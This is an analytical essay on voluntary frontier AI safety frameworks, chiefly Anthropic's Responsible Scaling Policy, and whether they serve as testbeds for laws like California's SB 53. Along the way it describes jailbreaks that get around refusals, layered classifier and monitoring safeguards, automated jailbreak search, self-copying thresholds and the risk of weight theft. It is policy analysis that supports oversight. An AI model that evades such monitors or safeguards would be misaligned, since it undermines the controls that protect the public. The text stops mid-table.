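# Voluntary AI safety frameworks as policy experiments and models for law

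## Safety frameworks and the argument for testing rules before law

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains highly capable AI models sets out how it will look for severe risks from those models and what it will do if it finds them. The risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one. No law required these documents when they first appeared.

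Some of the people behind voluntary safety frameworks hoped that laws would come later and be better as a result. Companies would try tests and safeguards, everyone would see which ones worked, and governments would then write those into law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted rules calling for safety frameworks from frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability). Three years of company practice and several sets of rules now make it possible to check whether that hope was justified.

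### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on the if-then commitment, a rule that safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, used the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that gave the expertise to anyone who asked would remove that protection.

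The "if" half of the commitment is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In the example, a model crosses the threshold when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise. Changing the person to a trained biologist, or the 10 percent to 50, could put the same model on the other side of the threshold.

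To find out where a model stands, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in, or they can connect participants by chat to a human expert who plays the part of a future model and see where people get stuck. Both methods are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most testers used quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but a good result shows much less, because answering questions is far easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. The results are therefore reassuring only while models are weak. Testers also have to work hard to draw out a model's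 best performance, since different prompts or extra tools can reveal abilities that a casual test misses. For these reasons, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the "then" half takes effect when a model seems near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

The "then" half lists the safeguards that reduce the risk. In this example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy of the model. Someone who stole them could undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing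 development as the threshold approaches.

Real frameworks are longer and less tidy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluation group METR, identifies nine recurring elements in the twelve frameworks and gives a count for each.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | To describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
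| Weight security | To protect the model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To limit dangerous uses of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | To hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | To stop building such a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in ways that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | To say when and how often tests happen | 9 |
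| Accountability | To set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the framework over time | 12 |

METR checked only whether each framework included an element, which is an easy standard to meet. Even so, three of the twelve frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, so they lack the "if" that an if-then commitment depends on.

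### From White House pledges to twelve frameworks

An earlier set of promises, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, did not say what a company would do if a test turned out badly. Companies promised to test major new models for biological, cyber and self-replication risks with the involvement of outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so the idea of a voluntary stage before law was there from the start.

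METR, with Karnofsky's help, proposed an answer the same year, and Anthropic adopted a version of it in September. OpenAI's framework, marked "Beta", followed late in 2023, and Google DeepMind's in the first half of 2024. The three already differed in that OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular levels of danger to particular consequences, while Google DeepMind listed thresholds and possible safeguards but left which safeguards would apply at each threshold to be decided case by case.

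In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model. They were to publish their frameworks by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just published theirs. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned expert assessment.

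The number of developers with a published framework then stopped growing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Companies that have a framework keep rewriting it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone, from 1.0 to 3.4. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) as Seoul signatories without a framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging both to publish one, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek and Alibaba had joined fifteen other Chinese companies in a set of domestic pledges in December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes those pledges as covering safety assessments before release and continuous testing afterwards, which makes them closer to the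 White House list than to an if-then commitment. Any lessons from the frameworks so far come from mostly American companies.

### The testbed argument

Karnofsky has made the fullest case for learning from frameworks before legislating, but he is not a neutral party. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he led the drafting of the heavily revised version of February 2026. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but it suits the companies, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

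In the September 2024 primer, Karnofsky wrote that voluntary if-then commitments would help developers plan which safeguards they needed by when, and would also prototype and "battle-test" a possible framework for regulation. In his rough timetable, more companies would publish commitments over one or two years and learn which procedures were practical. Formal standards and third-party audits would come next. Perhaps two years or so after the primer, policymakers could begin to base regulation on commitments that had proved workable. California's governor signed that state's frontier AI law after one year. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to give way under commercial pressure, and wrote that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

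Karnofsky's December 2024 article explains why he did not want to do the research first and make the commitments afterwards. Nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators can ask for trials with defined health outcomes. For AI models that might help to build weapons, there were no cases to study and no accident statistics, and a mature science of the risks could take decades. So Karnofsky proposed to treat risk management as software companies treat products, by releasing an early version, noticing the problems and fixing them. He granted that the resulting documents would be vague and poorly justified, but thought the realistic alternative was to have nothing. Companies can revise a policy as often as they like, while changing a law takes a new political fight each time, and an agency is hard to dismantle once created. On this view, it is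 sensible to test uncertain rules as company policies before making them law, because mistakes are easier to undo.

By February 2026, Karnofsky was describing three original goals for frameworks: to put pressure on companies to build safeguards in time, to test practices that could feed into policy, and to move people towards a shared view of the risks. On the second goal, he thought governments would find it easier to require a safeguard once many developers had adopted it or agreed that it mattered. Company practice would be a floor for regulation if political will turned out strong, and might be the best anyone would get if it turned out weak.

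The argument for testing rules before law combines two claims. The first is that trying safeguards reveals which of them reduce risk, and the second is that lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. The second can hold without the first, because a practice may spread when it is easy to adopt, and lawmakers may then require it because nobody objects, without anyone having found out whether it makes models safer. Karnofsky's later statements lean towards the second claim. He now expects that as companies adopt more risk-reducing measures that do not slow them down, regulation can come to require more of those measures. Legislators would then learn what the industry will tolerate, which is useful, but not necessarily which safeguards work.

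Wildeford supports the general sequence and cites aviation as a precedent, where practices that airlines adopted voluntarily later formed the basis of federal rules. He also notes that courts in negligence cases look at what similar companies normally do, so a common practice can gain some legal force without a statute. His doubts concern speed and stakes. Aviation had decades to develop its rules. A dam collapse in Pennsylvania in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to apply its lessons. This is a good objection to learning from accidents. It is a weaker objection to learning from evaluations and failed safeguards in models that are not yet capable of catastrophe, but the evaluations have to be informative because waiting to learn from a disaster is too dangerous.

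### Five premises

As a reason to let company practice run ahead of law, the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. Nobody knows in advance which rules work.
2. Companies that apply safety frameworks find out.
3. Outsiders can see what the companies found.
4. Lawmakers use it.
5. Lawmakers can still correct the resulting rules.

The premise that people did not know enough to write good rules in advance is most plausible for capability thresholds, because in 2023 nobody had good measurements of how much a model helps a novice with a weapon. It is less plausible for theft of model weights, since computer security is an old field, and Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both already drawing on guidelines from the research institute RAND. A rule that experts could have written in 2023 and that later experience supported with little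 change would be evidence against the premise. Ignorance is also a reason to experiment, but the experiments need not be voluntary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents California's law itself as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

Companies learn very little from running tests if a threshold is so loosely worded that no result would count as crossing it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Revisions that follow competitors rather than results would be another bad sign. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them conditional on what competitors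 do. A company that drops a pledge because its rivals would not match it has learned something about its market, but not whether the pause would have reduced the risk.

Zhu measured how visible framework changes are by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and checking whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed what had changed. For 64 percent of material changes, the account failed to state both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if a partial mention counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings undisclosed more often (70 percent) than strengthenings (52 percent). A language model did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Weakening is not in itself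 a bad sign, since a company that finds a rule useless ought to drop it, but outsiders cannot learn from the removal if they don't know that it happened, let alone why.

Lawmakers have clearly copied from the frameworks. The California legislature wrote into its law that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", a finding reproduced in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine bills, laws and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found four duties in all of them: to have a framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The most burdensome state bills failed, and the ones that passed mirror industry practice. But the premise also requires that the laws differ from what a legislator could have written in 2023 because of something a company learned after that. It is false if the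 statutes would read the same had no company ever run an evaluation.

Of the argument's premises, the one that laws can be corrected has the least evidence from AI, because AI laws are so new. That premise would be weakened if a defect that regulators and companies both acknowledge survived for years, because firms had built their procedures around it or because nobody wanted to reopen the bargain. Karnofsky's account of how hard laws are to change suggests this could happen. The worry is an old one in technology policy, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how it will develop.

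### What a law can take from a framework

"Lawmakers used the frameworks" can refer to any of four levels of borrowing. The levels in the later rows of this table require far more tested knowledge than those in the earlier rows.

| Level of borrowing | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Form | A developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, as under California's SB 53. |
| List of contents | The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, with the level left to the developer, also as under SB 53. |
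| Thresholds | A hypothetical law fixes the level itself, for instance at a model that significantly helps people with undergraduate science degrees to make and deploy a biological weapon, roughly the wording of Anthropic's 2025 policy. |
| Required safeguards | A hypothetical law bars release of a model above that level until skilled outside testers have tried and failed to get weapons advice from it. |

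Legislators can borrow the form of a framework as soon as a company publishes one. To borrow a threshold responsibly, they need to know that it is in roughly the right place and that some test can show where a model stands relative to it. To borrow a safeguard, they need to know that it holds up against people who try to defeat it. A testbed ought to produce this kind of knowledge. Some rules fall between form and threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice, for example, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but lets the developer define them. In February 2026 Karnofsky thought that a good part of the most promising legislation consisted of requiring companies to have something like a framework, and that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

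## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a trial

Anthropic has kept an unusually full record of how and why it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. After version 1.0 in September 2023, it rewrote the policy twice, as version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 3.0 in February 2026. It also made six smaller revisions, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The policy has an obvious flaw as an experiment, because Anthropic designed the rules, applied them to itself and judged the results. But it wrote its first rules before it had models that could test them, so readers can see which ones it kept.

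### The rules Anthropic started with

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, the US government's graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels for later.

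Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that would have produced the same model without any improvement in training methods. The tests had to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests would have to give a warning by 100. A model just under the warning level, at 99 units, would be tested again by 396, still well below 600.

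Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### Fixed tests and intervals did not last

The first problems were practical. Anthropic reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine were valuable for measuring misuse, but were slow and needed enough participants to give a meaningful signal. Its testers also found no clear line between trying extremely hard to draw out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

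In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways it had fallen short by October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, the testers had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict such a buffer with confidence.

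Version 2.0 dropped the buffer and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required an affirmative case, built from whatever evidence was available, that a model was far enough from a threshold. It demoted the self-copying threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt closer study, because it had decided that self-copying abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It admitted that it had chosen this threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

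The testbed argument predicts this kind of lesson. A law passed in 2023 with a three-month interval and a sixfold buffer would have forced companies to rush their tests and report a number that nobody knew how to measure. But the changes also gave Anthropic more discretion, even though it had noted in its 2024 reflections that specifying worrying test results in advance helps stop production pressure from loosening the standard.

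### The zone of ambiguity

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the result as a "zone of ambiguity". The company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a model was low, but the test results were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high.

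As Karnofsky warned in 2024, quick tests are reassuring only while models fail them. A set of questions cannot show whether a novice with the model's advice can carry out the steps in a laboratory, or notice and fix problems.

Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people work with actual biological materials, to get closer to the real task. Karnofsky described it as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, in which participants are assigned to groups at random. Anthropic had sketched the basic design of such experiments in version 1.0. Researchers recruit people with about as much expertise as a real attacker, give the model to only some of them, and compare how often the two groups succeed. When Anthropic released version 3.0, it said the evidence was still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time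 they finish.

Because of the delay, trials can reveal a danger but can't keep ruling one out as new models are released. If a trial finds that an old model gave novices a lot of help, the finding probably holds for its successors too, since they are usually more capable. But a finding of little help is almost no evidence about the model now on sale.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not established that a model had crossed the threshold. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. As part of its original plan, Anthropic had hoped to show its evidence to governments and other companies when a model reached a threshold and persuade them to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

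The threshold for automating AI research ran into similar trouble. Version 2.2 set it at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant that models would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive, so version 3.1 specified the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) measures the doubling against the fastest progress made without much help from AI over at least three generations of models.

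Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.1, a model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. In version 3.4, the model has to be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon without recruiting one. The new threshold describes Anthropic's concern better, but it is not obviously easier to test, and the same ambiguity may well return at the higher level.

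### What the ASL-3 safeguards achieved

The policy has succeeded most clearly in blocking misuse. ASL-3 sets separate standards for deployment and security, and the deployment standard is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get around the refusal.

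The plan Anthropic published in October 2024 had four layers. Access controls would vary the safeguards by user, so a vetted partner with a good reason could get an exemption. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each prompt, and each answer as the main model produced it. A slower monitoring system would use a cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Finally, staff would look for new jailbreaks, patch them quickly and retrain the classifiers on what they found.

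Anthropic concluded that the ASL-3 standard was feasible at a reasonable cost to the company, and that some other developers had since adopted similar classifiers. According to Karnofsky, the work required many busy teams to cooperate. The classifiers had to run inside the company's products and those of its partners, customers complained when the filters blocked legitimate work, and somebody had to rule on their requests for exemptions. Karnofsky believed the teams would not have reached the same level of protection without a public goal that leadership clearly supported, but he was less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

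A large developer can run these filters and stay in business. That is useful to know, but it does not show how much safer the filters make people. Their benefit depends partly on how much an unfiltered model would help an attacker, which the biology tests could not establish.

Anthropic has at least become better at looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses) that it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the bounty participants' combined findings. In October, about three months early, Anthropic counted the goal as met, though it was again assessing its own work.

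The security standard is harder to assess. Version 1.0 called for protection good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. By May 2024, about 8 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related areas. One of the main measures the company eventually adopted was a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because a large model's weights are very large files, the limit slows an intruder who tries to copy them and raises the chance of catching the theft. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from the many dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

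He also found that people inside Anthropic disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. In version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the safeguards, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. It explained in its changelog that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The reasoning is plausible, but a sceptic would also expect this sort of change from a company that sets its own standard and has a deadline to meet it.

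RAND defines Security Level 5 as security that can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

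### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic expected that its models might reach the higher thresholds within those two years, and the old policy would then have required safeguards that it did not think it could build alone. It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would defeat their purpose, and it changed its commitments instead.

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
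| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or holds back the model, with an exception that depends on other developers | No general promise to pause; Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Further safety levels, largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, also as a recommendation |
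| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards | A roadmap of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months |

The ASL-3 safeguards remain a commitment whatever competitors do. Beyond those, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund’s assessment for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

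Roadmap goals are public but not binding. The risk reports are more novel, because Anthropic must use them to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and they cover some models that it uses only internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, which gives outside critics specific claims to challenge. It also includes a list of limitations and a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own model. But Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. In version 3.2, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the board, to ask for a review at other times.

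### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

The argument over version 3.0 was mostly about the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Critics said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that some people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that the policy was never a commitment if Anthropic could rewrite it as soon as it became burdensome.

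Karnofsky replied that the policy had always included an exception. In version 1.0 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic widened it in the second version to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That exception was in a footnote, while the promise was in the opening lines. Karnofsky is right that the exception existed, but an ordinary reader would still have thought the promise was firm, as the critics say. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

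He also argued that the promise put enormous pressure on the people assessing risk to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to the company and, he thought, of little benefit to the public. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself. This account comes from one insider who had pushed for the change for a year. However, it is more believable because it is awkward for a company to say this about its own risk assessments.

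When the person who measures a risk is also penalised for a bad result, one can either reduce the penalty or have someone else measure the risk. Banking regulators have faced the same choice with banks that measure their own risks. Anthropic reduced the penalty and put off most of the outside measurement. Karnofsky's reasons for the delay were that no established organisations could do the work, and that a company has little defence against an unfair verdict from a reviewer it chose itself. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help to create such organisations by committing to work with them. They had been rather negative about the new policy at first, but on balance they still preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep.

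Anthropic's other reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It was still making this case in June 2026, when it argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

Anthropic nevertheless went on to delay new models. In September, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, the company activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general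 release of new advanced models on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training as well.

Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests that acting alone can be less damaging than Anthropic had feared when it dropped the promise. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and holding back a release hurts a company less than stopping development, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called infeasible and undesirable. The pause also leaves Anthropic to decide when to resume.

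### What lawmakers could have learned

The most useful lesson for legislators is about the burden of proof. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place when it could no longer show that the risk was low. A law that required safeguards only after tests proved a model dangerous would probably not have required them in May 2025, or for at least nine months afterwards. The trial also gave legislators a reason to keep test intervals and safety margins out of a statute, since Anthropic kept its own for only thirteen months. And they could have required large developers to screen for chemical and biological weapons requests, with some confidence that this was practical.

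Not all of this was public in time to inform SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. The revisions of version 2.0 and the activation of ASL-3 were already public, but Anthropic published its account of the zone of ambiguity five months after the signing. The warning about state attackers came from RAND and did not depend on the trial.

The policy could not have shown where a biological threshold should lie or how much the classifiers reduce the chance of an attack. It also did not test whether a firm promise to pause would hold under commercial pressure, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it.

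## Whether differing frameworks work as experiments

Twelve companies have safety frameworks, and no two are the same. On the testbed argument, these differences should be useful. If one company releases a model with filters and another releases a similar model without them, people can compare what happens. Americans have long defended federalism in the same way. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, trace the idea to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. AI companies' experiments do carry risk for others, because a company whose safeguards fail against a would-be bioterrorist endangers people who never used its products. The differences between frameworks are therefore worth having only if people can learn a good deal from them.

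### What makes a difference informative

A policy experiment has five requirements. The policies must really differ. People must measure the results the same way everywhere, and outsiders must be able to see those results. People must also be able to distinguish the policies' effects from the effects of other causes. Someone must then use the findings.

Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) showed how easily an official can credit a policy with something it did not do. After a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, Connecticut's governor cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor announced that the program had saved 40 lives. But deaths varied from year to year, and they usually fall after a record year even without a new policy. Dry weather or more seat belts could also have helped. Campbell and a colleague then compared several years of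 deaths in Connecticut with those in similar states nearby. Connecticut's rate fell faster than theirs after the crackdown, so they concluded that the crackdown had done some good. They could make this comparison only because the other states had recorded their own deaths and had not cracked down at the same time.

Governments may also run too few experiments. A government that tries something new takes the risk, while others can wait and copy whatever works. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, described how this free-riding gives politicians less reason to experiment.

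Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, added that governments may choose experiments that are too different for them to learn from each other's results. In their model, two districts prefer somewhat different policies. Each district picks a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. After seeing both results, it keeps its own policy or switches to its neighbor's. Copying is useful when a district's own experiment fails and its neighbor's succeeds, which has a one in four chance of happening if experiments succeed half the time.

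A district loses less by copying its neighbor's policy when the two policies are similar, so both districts gain if they experiment with policies closer together than they would each like. If a district's loss from an unwelcome policy rises with the square of the policy's distance from its ideal, and the two ideals are not too far apart, each district should move a quarter of the way towards the other. Left alone, the districts move apart instead, each choosing a policy that its neighbor will not want to copy so that the neighbor has to run its own experiment. Callander and Harstad found that a central government can improve matters by promising to impose one of the two policies on everyone later, because each district then competes to have its own policy chosen.

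Some of this applies to AI companies. A laboratory trial with novices is expensive, and its results help every developer. But a company with costly safeguards usually wants its rivals to copy them, so it has less reason to make its framework hard to imitate. A government could promise to write the most successful framework into law. But unless somebody measured safety, companies would probably compete to offer the framework that is easiest to comply with.

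### One biological threshold at five companies

Biological weapons should be a good case for comparison, since most frameworks cover them. The table shows Anthropic's 2026 policy alongside the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of the table's wording comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) and from Stelling and colleagues. Where a company has two biological thresholds, the table gives the lower one.

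| Company | Threshold | Evaluation | Safeguard | If the safeguard is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon with catastrophic potential | No fixed tests; the company must argue convincingly that the risk has not risen significantly | ASL-3 filters and monitoring that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to beat consistently | ASL-3 applies whatever rivals do, but there is no general promise to pause |
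| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Several ways of drawing out a model's full ability; results go to an internal advisory group | A list of potential measures to resist jailbreaks, monitor use and vet users | A halt to development, but only at a higher "Critical" threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help measured in "reference scenarios" | Security at a level defined by RAND, and deployment measures that it "may include" | No clear promise to halt |
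| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Threat scenarios and the steps that could lead to them | Measures that reduce the risk to "moderate levels" | A halt to development |
| xAI | A level of harm: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Critical steps in a five-step account of making a weapon | Refusals and output monitoring, with no link to levels of ability | It "may" shut the system down temporarily |

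The thresholds look similar but use different baselines. Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 14 percent chance with a model that anyone can download, and a 15 percent chance with a company's new model. Against OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, the new model adds ten percentage points and could well cross the threshold. Against the downloadable model, it adds only one point, so it hardly "uniquely" enables anything and might need no further safeguards under Meta's wording. Google DeepMind also compares its models with widely available ones.

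The companies have reached different conclusions about real models too. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its threshold, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful to a novice, or Google DeepMind may have a higher threshold or want stronger evidence before it acts. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the companies' conclusions, so these are little help in deciding where a threshold should be.

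Even the company applying a threshold may be unsure what it means. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower of its two biological thresholds. It also admitted that "many models already" passed the higher one if read literally, and it rewrote that threshold in July.

### What the comparative studies scored

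METR's survey recorded only whether each framework contained a given element. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the risks that companies cover and the tiers they use. It notes that frameworks commonly call for an evaluation before the company applies safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. Comparing the two could in principle show what each safeguard achieves, if companies measured risk in a common unit.

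Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent, using criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers each scored the frameworks on different criteria, and two others checked the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best provision for each criterion from all the frameworks would have scored 54.

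| Area | Median | Best of all frameworks combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
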